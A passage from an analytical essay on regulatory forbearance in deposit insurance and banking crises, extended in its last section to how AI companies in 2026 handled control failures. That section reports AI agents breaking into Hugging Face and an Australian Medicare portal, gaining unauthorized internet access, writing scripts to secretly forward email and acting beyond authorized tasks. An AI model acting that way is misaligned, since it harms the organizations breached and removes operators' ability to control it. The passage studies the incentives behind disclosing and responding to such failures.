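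Two of the published models give reasons to read such evidence cautiously. If Shapiro and Skeie are right, a regulator may leave a bank alone in order to look poor, so new money would not always end a delay. This should matter less when the amount is public, as with an appropriation from Congress, because the regulator cannot then pretend to have less. If the regulator is behaving as Mailath and Mester suggest, it is breaking an earlier promise because waiting now looks cheaper. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from ordinary hope, since in both cases the officials respond to forecasts and ignore the fund's balance. The two cases would differ in what the officials had said they would do before the institution got into trouble.

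## Other insurers and governments, with and without the money

If a shortage of money makes officials slow to act on failures, insurers and governments with less money should act later than those with more. State deposit insurers in the 1980s, European governments after 2008 and the FDIC in two banking crises had very different amounts of money, and most of them behaved roughly as predicted. But officials in Ohio delayed even while their insurance fund could probably have paid, and the FDIC closed many banks late despite having a large credit line.

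### Ohio's private fund and Home State Savings

In early 1985 the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund insured 70 thrifts that had no federal insurance. The fund was private, chartered under state law, and promised to cover every deposit in full. Each member placed 2 percent of its insured deposits with the fund, which by then held about $130 million. As with FSLIC's secondary reserve, the members counted this money among their own assets. The Ohio Division of Savings and Loans, a separate state agency, examined the thrifts.

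The largest member, Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati, borrowed heavily from E.S.M. Government Securities (ESM), a small dealer in Florida. As collateral, Home State handed over securities worth far more than the loans. If ESM could not return them, Home State would lose the difference. In *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, Kane (1989) used legislative hearings and sworn testimony to work out what state officials knew about this risk.

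State examiners found in July 1980 that Home State was borrowing more than the rules allowed. In August 1981 they learned that the Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago had a low opinion of ESM. In 1982 examiner Sylvester Hentschel gave Home State their agency's lowest rating. The head of the agency still approved ten new branches for Home State shortly before leaving office in early 1983, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Official Says Ailing Ohio S&L Got Special Treatment*.

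In a February 1983 memo, Hentschel warned the incoming head of a "veritable time-bomb." Home State had borrowed $84 million from ESM against securities that had cost $209 million, so it stood to lose $125 million. Its net worth was less than $12 million, and the insurance fund had about $65 million. The possible loss was almost $50 million more than the thrift and its insurer could cover together.

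Hentschel wanted his superiors to act, but they settled for agreements that Home State repeatedly broke. The next table lists some figures from the state's files, as Kane reports them.

| $ million | Total assets | Reported net worth | Unrealized losses on some government securities | Borrowing other than deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | 579 | 14 | 22 | 199 |
| June 1982 | 560 | 12 | 31 | 84 |
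| September 1983 | 1,146 | 16 | 47 | 615 |

Seven months after the memo, Home State was twice its mid-1982 size and owed more than seven times as much to lenders other than its depositors.

Judging by the same figures, the fund could probably have paid if the state had acted early. Subtracting the unrealized losses from net worth gives a shortfall of about $8 million in June 1981 and $19 million in June 1982. These amounts leave out any loss on the dealings with ESM, which was already insolvent, so the true shortfall was probably larger. But Kane says the losses were still small when examiners first found the problem in 1980. Lack of money therefore poorly explains the first year or two of delay. It better explains the delay after the memo, when the possible loss was nearly twice the size of the fund.

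As with FSLIC, Kane thinks that officials were protecting their careers. In his model, an official who hides a failure and leaves before anyone discovers it has a career worth *V*<sub>C</sub>. If the failure comes out during the official's term, the career is worth only *V*<sub>M</sub>. Honest disclosure gives a value in between, *V*<sub>R</sub>. If *p* is the chance of getting away with it, the official hides the failure when

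$$p\,V_C+(1-p)\,V_M>V_R$$

In Kane's example, disclosing a failure cuts the value of an official's career to half, and being caught hiding one cuts it to a third. The official therefore hides the failure unless the chance of getting away with it is below one in four.

The size of the fund does not appear in the formula, but Kane assumes that both disclosure and discovery do more damage when the hidden loss is larger. If a larger loss lowers the two values to 40 and 30 percent of *V*<sub>C</sub>, the official will now hide the failure unless the chance of success is below about one in seven. A shortage makes hiding more attractive in this model, but a full fund would not stop officials from hiding failures. There may also have been a more personal reason in Ohio, where the governor had political ties to Home State's chief executive.

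### What happened when the state tried to replace the fund

ESM collapsed on March 4, 1985. Home State faced a loss of about $145 million, and its depositors withdrew about $154 million that week, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Annual Report 1985*. Home State's offices did not reopen after March 8, four years and eight months after the first warning. Its loss used up the insurance fund, so the other members could no longer count their payments to the fund as assets, which reduced their combined net worth by about a third.

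On March 13 the state created a new fund to insure about $3.6 billion in deposits, with $50 million of its own money and $40 million from the surviving thrifts. Kane points out that the survivors had just lost about $76 million in the old fund, so taking another $40 million from them added nothing to the resources behind their deposits. Depositors withdrew $23 million from the seven worst-hit thrifts in the Cincinnati area on March 13 and $60 million the next day. On March 15 the governor ordered all the fund's thrifts to close.

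The panic eased after March 20, when the legislature promised to cover losses that FSLIC might suffer through mid-1987 on the thrifts it took over from the Ohio fund. Kane estimated that a private guarantor would have charged $38 million to $112 million for that promise, but the state never had to pay on it. The promise probably worked better than the new fund because it brought in federal insurance and the state did not cap it at an amount depositors could see was too small.

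The state did have to pay for Home State itself. It promised about $120 million to the thrift that bought Home State and expected to recover some of that through lawsuits. Home State's depositors had no access to their money until June 14. The insurance fund could not pay, but Ohio had a budget surplus at the time of the crisis, and Kane thought the state could have committed $120 million to a new fund without much difficulty. He suspects that the governor closed the other thrifts partly to make the legislature and the federal government share the cost.

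### Maryland and North Carolina

Ohio's fund was one of eleven state-sponsored funds that together insured about 650 thrifts in late 1984. Four of the eleven later became insolvent. The next large fund to fail was Maryland's, in May 1985. It insured 102 thrifts and had $160 million for losses, plus $80 million to lend to members that ran short of cash.

Its second-largest member, Old Court Savings and Loan, had $839 million in assets and was paying high interest rates to raise money for risky construction loans. State examiners reported numerous violations there in May 1983. The fund's staff asked its board in August 1984 to order Old Court to stop making such loans. A committee unanimously agreed in December, and the board voted for an order in February 1985 but never issued it. The state took control of Old Court in May 1985. By the following January, officials estimated its losses at $208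 million, more than the whole insurance fund.

An order to stop lending would not have used the fund's money. A shortage of money can explain the delay only if the board feared that an order would alarm depositors and start a run the fund could not cover. There is some evidence of that fear. In March 1985, a week after Ohio's fund failed, Maryland's insurer persuaded state officials to drop a bill requiring thrifts to say in their advertisements that the state did not back them. In late April, when federal officials predicted a major run, the insurer's managers said that a new chief executive at Old Court would solve the problem.

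North Carolina's private insurer had plenty of capital, and when the Ohio crisis came, it told its members to apply for federal insurance at once. It strengthened its own system while closing down in an orderly way. Kane credits North Carolina's better outcome partly to its willingness to produce reliable information and to reinforce its fund in time. But he does not describe a North Carolina thrift with losses like those at Home State or Old Court. The insurer's managers may have been open because they had enough money or because they had few losses to admit.

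### Guarantees instead of capital in Europe

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks across the eurozone needed help. There was no common European fund to provide it, so each government had to decide how much to help with its own money. In *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2020), Acharya, Steffen and colleagues collected the aid measures that governments gave to individual banks, mainly from the European Commission's public register. Of the 830 banks in their sample, 76 received aid.

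A government could guarantee a bank's borrowing or put in new capital. Suppose a bank has assets worth €98 million and owes €100 million. With a guarantee, it can keep borrowing to repay lenders who want their money back. The government pays almost nothing at first, but the bank still owes €2 million more than it owns. If the government puts in €7 million of capital instead, the bank has a net worth of €5 million, but the government has to find the €7 million immediately. FSLIC faced a similar choice between paying cash and promising to pay later.

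Acharya and colleagues followed the banks from Lehman's failure to the end of 2009. They estimated how a government's finances affected the chance that a bank not yet aided would receive aid on a given day. They controlled for each bank's size, capital, profits and short-term borrowing, and for the state of the country's other banks, its household debt and the timing of its elections. Their main measure of a government's ability to pay was its revenue as a share of national income. They also looked at its total debt, the part due soon, and whether the country as a whole was borrowing from abroad.

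When government revenue was higher by 1 percent of national income, a bank was about 30 percent more likely to receive new capital, the form of help that required cash. Governments with more debt due soon were less likely to provide it. But none of the measures predicted whether a bank would receive aid of any kind, so governments with weaker finances helped their banks about as often as others did.

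This fits a shortage of money, although government revenue is an imperfect measure of it. Governments that tax more may also be more willing to intervene in business. The estimated effect compounds, so a difference of five percentage points in revenue would make new capital almost four times as likely, which seems a lot for ability to pay alone to explain. The eurozone had only 16 members in 2009, so a few countries with unusual politics could affect the result. The finding about debt due soon is more convincing, because such debt puts direct pressure on a government's cash. Total debt had no clear effect by itself, but when the researchers included all the measures together, governments with more debt were *more* likely to provide capital. The researchers suggest that these governments were simply more willing to spend.

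The study measures how governments responded, not how soon they admitted a bank was in trouble. People learn from a public guarantee that something is wrong. But a government that gives one can put off deciding how large the bank's losses are, whereas a government that provides capital needs some idea of how much will be enough.

### What the weak banks did next

Acharya and colleagues also studied what happened from 2009 to 2012 to banks that still had too little capital at the end of 2009. They counted a bank as undercapitalized if its main regulatory capital ratio was below 8 percent or, if it did not report that ratio, if its equity was below 3 percent of assets. They also included banks with an exceptionally high share of bad loans.

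These banks had often been in worse condition before the crisis, so comparing them with healthier ones would not show the effect of leaving them weak. The researchers estimated each bank's chance of ending up undercapitalized, given its earlier condition and its government's finances. They then gave more weight to banks whose outcomes were less likely under those estimates. An undercapitalized bank with an estimated chance of 20 percent received a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, while one with a chance of 80 percent received 1/0.8, or 1.25.

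The study treats a surprising shortage of capital as a sign that the government could have acted but chose not to. In its example, leaving a weak German bank without capital is a clearer case of forbearance than doing the same with a similar Irish bank, because Germany could more easily have paid. This part of the study is therefore mostly about the harm from leaving banks weak, whatever the government's reason.

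The undercapitalized banks lost more of their equity over the next three years and borrowed more from the European Central Bank. They cut lending by about 1 percent of their total assets, while better-capitalized banks raised it by 2 percent. They also bought far more securities, including bonds of governments that investors had begun to distrust. They lent less to healthy companies but more to some weak ones that were paying unusually low interest, probably to avoid recording losses on earlier loans to them. The undercapitalized banks were no more likely to default, which the researchers attribute to the central bank's loans. Some of the cost that governments had avoided in 2009 thus came back as central bank support and worse lending.

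In a VoxEU article, the researchers argued for shared European funding, so that a bank's rescue would depend less on its home country's finances.

### Closures when many banks are weak

In the model, the outcome depends on the size of the failure relative to the available money. A government may be able to pay for one insolvent bank but not ten. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinc (2011) tested whether governments act more slowly when many banks are weak. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks in the sample, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions acquired 32.

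The banks that governments took over or closed had been losing an average of 1.9 percent of their assets a year. Their capital averaged 4.4 percent of assets, compared with 9.3 percent at the banks that survived. Brown and Dinc infer that many had been losing money for several years before the government acted.

Among banks with the same capital and profits, governments took over or closed banks at a rate 15 to 40 percent higher in countries where the rest of the banking system was fairly strong (the 75th percentile of other banks' health) than where it was fairly weak (the 25th percentile). The result held after the researchers allowed for economic growth, interest rates, financial crises, elections and loans from the International Monetary Fund.

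A shortage of healthy buyers seems a less likely explanation for the delay, because in 34 of the 40 cases the government took over the bank and kept it running, so it did not need a buyer immediately. Brown and Dinc also found no sign that private acquisitions became rarer when other banks were weak, although 32 acquisitions is a small sample.

Evidence about government budgets suggests more directly that money mattered. The effect of weak banks was stronger when the government's deficit was above the sample median of about 1.5 percent of national income. A large deficit alone did not make closures rarer. These results are close to what the model predicts, since a government with a deficit can still pay for one small failure but may not be able to start paying for a whole banking system.

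Brown and Dinc also tested two fears that might make a government wait even if it had money. Closing one bank might hurt others that had lent to it, or make depositors suspect that other banks were in the same condition. Neither fear seemed to explain the delay. But the tests were fairly crude. They used annual figures for loans that often last only overnight, and treated a credit rating as a sign that the public already knew about a bank's condition. The study also left out guarantees and emergency loans, so some governments that appeared to do nothing may have used these cheaper forms of help, as many European governments later did.

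### An insolvent bank fund that could borrow

The FDIC's fund for banks had more than $10 billion in September 1990. Reischauer (1992) told a House committee that the money was gone by August 1992 and that CBO expected the fund to end the fiscal year $7 billion in deficit. CBO's figure included a reserve for the next year's failures, a kind of reserve that FSLIC had left out of its accounts for most of its existence.

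Congress had dealt with the shortage the previous December by passing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which let the FDIC borrow up to $30 billion to cover losses. Insured institutions would repay this borrowing through their premiums. The FDIC could also borrow working capital to hold the assets of failed banks until it sold them. CBO expected the agency to resolve about 600 banks from 1992 to 1995, at a loss of $39 billion, and to repay its loans by 2000.

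The money allowed the FDIC to keep closing failed institutions. The FDIC's *Crisis and Response* counts 179 failures of banks and thrifts in 1992. Subtracting the 59 that Curry and Shibut attribute to the RTC leaves about 120, more than twice the number of thrifts that FSLIC resolved in 1986, the first year it reported a deficit. The RTC, which did similar work, nearly stopped resolving thrifts because its money expired in April 1992.

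The comparison is imperfect because the bank fund also had an easier problem. Commercial banks earned a record $7.6 billion in the first quarter of 1992, while the thrift industry had earned about $100 million in all of 1986. Lending to the bank fund was therefore less likely to cost taxpayers anything, and Congress could approve the loan without admitting that taxpayers would pay for a rescue. Low short-term interest rates also helped weak banks. Fewer banks failed than CBO expected, and the fund was back in surplus in 1993.

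The credit line would not have covered every possible failure. Reischauer warned that if the largest troubled banks failed at average rates and with average losses, the cost would "dwarf the fund's recently buttressed resources." He said it was highly uncertain how, or even whether, regulators would close such banks. Even with $30 billion available, the FDIC could have faced failures too costly to admit if a few very large banks had failed together.

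The RTC's shortage of money might have spread to the FDIC, which had been adequately funded. The new thrift insurance fund was due to take over the RTC's remaining cases in October 1993 with only about $1 billion, and the FDIC could draw on the same $30 billion for both that fund and the bank fund. CBO thought the bank fund would need less than $20 billion of it, but the RTC's unpaid cases could have taken the rest and more.

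Reischauer also showed why a delay could look attractive to an official looking only at the 1993 budget. Postponing the RTC's work by six months could cut the agency's own net outlays that year from $35 billion to nothing. But its outlays would then rise by $25 billion in 1994 and by about $10 billion in 1995, and the thrifts' continuing losses would add several billion dollars to the final cost.

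### Closures with a fund below zero, 2009 to 2011

The financial crisis that began in 2007 led to some 500 bank failures, according to the FDIC's *Bank Supervision*. The FDIC's single fund for banks and thrifts fell to about minus $21 billion at the end of 2009 and stayed negative until 2011. Closures still rose from 140 in 2009 to 157 in 2010, then fell to 92 in 2011. FSLIC had also reported a deficit while hundreds of its thrifts were insolvent, but the FDIC, unlike FSLIC, still had the means to close failed institutions.

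In May 2009 Congress raised the FDIC's credit line at the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily allowed up to $500 billion if the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed it was necessary. The FDIC did not borrow from the credit line. Instead, at the end of 2009, it collected about $46 billion from banks, which paid 13 quarters of premiums at once.

The prepayment gave the FDIC cash without immediately improving its net worth. Suppose a bank owes $1 million in premiums each quarter and prepays $13 million. It records the prepayment as an asset and writes off $1 million each quarter. The FDIC receives $13 million in cash but also owes the bank 13 quarters of insurance, so its net worth rises only as it earns the premiums.

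The FDIC thus avoided the double counting in FSLIC's secondary reserve. When the prepayment arrangement ended in 2013, the FDIC expected to return $5.7 billion in unused funds, and American Banker's *FDIC to Refund Nearly $6B in Overpaid Assessments* reported that the refund would not affect the fund's balance. Banks could bear the prepayment partly because the industry was much larger than its failed banks. Asking thrifts in 1986 to prepay several years of premiums would have further strained an industry that was barely profitable.

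Even with this money, the FDIC tried to save cash. It sold many failed banks under what it calls loss sharing, a promise to pay part of the buyer's future losses on certain assets. This resembled FSLIC's 1988 guarantees, except that buyers bore a share of the losses. A buyer who will pay 20 cents of each dollar lost has more reason to look after a bad loan than one who will pay nothing.

The FDIC also differed from FSLIC in ways unrelated to its finances. It had more independence, more experienced staff and, since 1991, a legal duty to act promptly. The closures of 2009 to 2011 show that an insurer can keep closing failed banks with a negative fund balance, but not how much the FDIC's credit line helped it do so.

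### Late closures under the 1991 rules

The 1991 Act was meant to reduce supervisors' freedom to wait. Supervisors had to take tougher measures as a bank's capital fell, and generally had to close the bank or put it under government control within 90 days of its tangible equity falling to 2 percent of assets. They could delay if they documented why another course would work better. The Act also required the FDIC to choose the resolution method that would cost its fund least, except in rare cases that threatened the whole financial system.

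Failures would cost the insurer very little if supervisors could close every bank while it still had 2 percent of real capital, but in practice they were often expensive. GAO reviewed the rules in 2011 and found that every failed bank that had come under them for low capital since 2008 had caused a loss to the fund. The economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White (2017) estimated that closing failed banks earlier would have saved the FDIC a substantial part of what it spent on them.

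One reason is that the deadlines depend on recorded capital. Suppose a bank records assets of $100 million and owes depositors $98 million, so its recorded capital has just fallen to 2 percent. If the assets would sell for only $85 million, the FDIC loses $13 million even if supervisors close the bank that day. The supervisors would have met the deadline but still acted too late, because the bank had kept bad loans on its books at too high a value.

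More money for the FDIC would not correct the recorded values of banks' assets, though it might make supervisors less reluctant to demand that banks correct them. Reischauer warned in 1992 that banks' financial statements misstated what their assets were worth. Kane proposed that insurers regularly publish estimates of the market value of their guarantees, so that taxpayers could see the losses before a bank ran out of recorded capital. He also wanted insurers to threaten weak institutions with a takeover unless their owners added capital well before insolvency. The 1991 rules moved partway toward the second proposal but still relied mainly on recorded values.

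### Crumbling concrete in English schools

Public bodies outside finance may also avoid looking for faults they cannot afford to fix. English schools are a possible example. Many have roofs made of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete, a lightweight material used from the 1950s to the 1990s that can fail with little warning. Part of a roof collapsed at a primary school in Kent on a weekend in July 2018, but nobody was hurt.

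The Department for Education and the local councils' association warned school authorities about the material later that year. In March 2022 the department asked them whether their buildings contained it, and that September it began paying for specialist surveys. On August 31, 2023, five years after the collapse and days before the new school year, it told just over 100 schools and colleges to close the affected parts of their buildings unless they had made them safe.

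Jonathan Slater, the department's top official until 2020, said in September 2023 that the department had told the Treasury that 300 to 400 schools a year needed rebuilding. He said the Treasury paid for 100 a year, and that the government later cut the number to 50.

That is evidence that a lack of money slowed rebuilding, but it does not establish that officials slowed the search because they could not pay for what they might find. Local councils, charitable trusts and other bodies were responsible for most school buildings, which also made a national search slow. The department widened its search in 2022, before the government had promised to pay for removing the concrete from every affected school. It ordered the closures of August 2023 after concrete that surveyors had considered low-risk failed that summer, so new evidence about the danger explains the timing better than new money.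 Records of officials rejecting or postponing surveys because of the likely repair bill would be much stronger evidence that cost slowed the search.

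## What admitting an AI control failure costs, and who can pay

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents, AI systems that use computers to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' systems. These were AI control failures because the agents acted outside the limits their operators had set and the safeguards did not stop them. Each company had to decide whether to stop the work that led to the intrusion, whom to tell, and whether to delay a product. As at FSLIC, the people who had to declare the failure mostly worked for the organization that would pay for the response. But most of the responses lasted only weeks, so the cases are little evidence of what a company would do if the right response took a year.

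### Who has to recognize the failure

Employees usually get the first chance to admit a control failure. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had noticed similar activity a month earlier. Two weeks after the alert, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

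Stopping one evaluation wastes some computing time and delays a result. Those losses would have been minor for OpenAI, so avoiding them is a poor explanation for the June 27 decision. The staff probably misjudged what they were seeing.

Executives and the board make the larger decisions, such as pausing all training or holding back a product. OpenAI (2026) put its review of the Hugging Face attack under its board's Safety and Security Committee. These decisions can be expensive. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, a tenth of it from its newest model. Taking that model offline for 19 days costs about $310 million, less whatever customers spend on its older models. Some customers may also switch to a rival permanently.

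A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and both improve at the same speed, an 11-day pause leaves it well ahead, but a six-month pause leaves it three months behind. The lead works somewhat like an insurance fund's reserves, since it limits how long a response can take before the company falls behind. But a company that has used up its lead can't replenish it by borrowing from the Treasury, as an insurance fund might.

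An outside evaluator, a firm or institute that tests models for their developers, has less to lose from a pause, but it may depend on the developer for fees and access. If it finds a serious failure, it has to tell its client and decide whether to tell anyone else. A regulator loses no revenue from a pause, but it needs enough staff to investigate and a law that clearly applies, and a company may challenge its decision in court.

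Admitting a failure can also bring lawsuits. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to his office, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. No court has ruled on the claims. A company watching the case might conclude that counting fewer incidents is safer. But the attorney general also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so a company that stays silent could be sued too.

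### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Some companies decided in advance what they would do if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be sure the model would be safe. The third version, released in February 2026, does not include that pledge (Anthropic 2026).

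Under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). One executive explained that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The old pledge gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had reached the threshold, because that finding could require a pause too damaging for the company to carry out. Dropping the pledge made the finding easier to admit but also made a pause less likely. The February change is good evidence that such a damaging response is hard to promise. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so it is not evidence of concealment.

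GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that a company should be open about its constraints instead of maintaining commitments it will not follow. GovAI valued the new policy's regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

It is debatable how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that walking back a promise harms a company even if the promise was never a hard commitment. Rivals and the public then have less reason to believe the company's later pledges.

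### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and Critical. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers but limited its full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

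This counts against a simple version of the pattern, in which a company avoids admitting anything serious. But a model reaches the Critical level because of what it can do, and a very capable model can still be under control. OpenAI could also afford the response, because it could keep the most dangerous capabilities from most customers and still sell the rest of the model.

OpenAI might have found the same admission harder if the only acceptable response had been to withhold Astra altogether. The short gap between the announcement and the release does not show that OpenAI timed the finding to suit the launch, because the company had publicly raised the possibility almost four weeks earlier.

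### What the law requires

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no US federal law clearly requires a company to disclose that its agents have broken out. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. All three states define critical safety incidents narrowly, and no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

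These laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify in advance how they must respond. This helps when a response may be unaffordable, because a company can report an incident before it knows whether it has to pause. But if the laws define incidents narrowly, part of the problem returns. Reporting anything outside the definition is voluntary, and a company that does so takes on legal and commercial risks that a less open rival avoids.

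In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are not enough.

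Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that by mid-October the Commission had not announced that either company had broken the law.

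Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover these incidents, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. According to a Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, a company that admits an escape may also be admitting that the Act applies to it. A company unsure whether its agents reached anyone in Europe would have a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

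In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on advanced AI. Fischer and Presta write that it commits them to four layers of controls and audits. According to the Associated Press, these include an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could recognize failures that staff had missed or played down. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored the auditor would mainly risk its reputation.

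### The cases of 2026

The table lists seven cases in which a company or government responded to a possible loss of control or to weak safeguards. The discovery dates matter most, because a company cannot avoid admitting something it does not know about.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models at three organizations | From April | Probably late July | July 30 | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some training for several weeks |
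| Way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | By June 12 | By Amazon researchers | To the U.S. government, by June 12 | Export controls; Anthropic took the model offline until July 1 |
| OpenAI agent in Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency | Apology on September 28 and new safeguards |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 19 and 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until August 28 |
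| Gemini at three companies | Not given | Not given | Nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked | Not given |
| OpenAI model with unauthorized internet access | September 20 | September 20 | By September 25 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior in tests | Not given | During internal tests | September 28, in the press | OpenAI shelved the planned October release |

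Anadolu Agency's report on the Claude intrusions gives the April and July 30 dates, and Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Path to Astra* is the source for the August pauses. Reuters covered the last case in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reporting that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks.

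Unlike the other cases, the Fable 5 case involved people getting around a model's safeguards, not an agent acting on its own. It belongs in the table because it shows who can order an expensive response. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the U.S. government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

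### Why disclosures came late

AI agents' actions often became public months after they happened. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 percent of the incidents came with a full explanation of the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

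The 70 days include both the time a company takes to discover what its agent did and the time it then takes to decide to tell someone. Only the second delay can be avoidance. In the Medicare case, according to documents tabled in Australia's parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 and emailed the agency on September 10. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 and knew about it for at least 29.

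OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, after the Hugging Face attack gave it reason to look. This explains the first delay well but less of the second, because by August 12 the company knew which portal its agent had entered. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI had waited to finish its internal investigation and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) includes an apology for how the company handled the response.

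If California's 15-day deadline had applied to this incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by August 15. A first report can be short, since the company can correct it later.

The Australian government also contributed to the delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity and AI safety officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. The government had no AI product to protect, so at least some of the delay came from ordinary bureaucracy.

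OpenAI acted much faster after the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an attack on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and made a public statement on July 21. But Hugging Face had already disclosed on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in the intrusion. OpenAI's early updates were also brief, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts them with Hugging Face's detailed account.

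Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as avoidance. It apparently began reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack, found three intrusions and disclosed them on July 30. If the review began after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic took at most two weeks to find and disclose them. The earliest intrusion happened in April, so almost all of the delay came from Anthropic not having looked for intrusions sooner.

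A company can avoid having to report past failures by never checking its old logs, where it may find them. The 2026 cases do not show that any company held back a search for this reason. Once the Hugging Face attack became public, both OpenAI and Anthropic searched very widely. In September, Axios reported that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, as quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Sorting that many takes time even if everyone wants to be open.

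In September, OpenAI announced six more incidents and plans for a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior (Kobie 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). In October it announced another four, including two that it rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In November it disclosed, within weeks of the episode, that an agent had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

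One would expect these disclosures from a company that wants to be open, but also from a company under investigation, since regulators might find the incidents anyway. The November case was easy to admit because it harmed nobody and required no expensive response.

### Whether the pauses count against the pattern

OpenAI paused training twice in two months, so AI companies do not avoid every admission that might cost them money. But the FSLIC pattern applies only to responses that a company cannot afford, so whether the pauses are evidence against it depends on their length and scope.

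In August, OpenAI paused training related to its next products for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the September pause, teams of its own agents tried to break out, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. A developer with a lead of just one month would have stayed ahead after either pause.

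Short pauses might also have been enough. If a problem takes 11 days to fix, stopping for longer only adds to the cost. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI stopped for as long as the problem required or for as long as it could afford. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, said on October 22 that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

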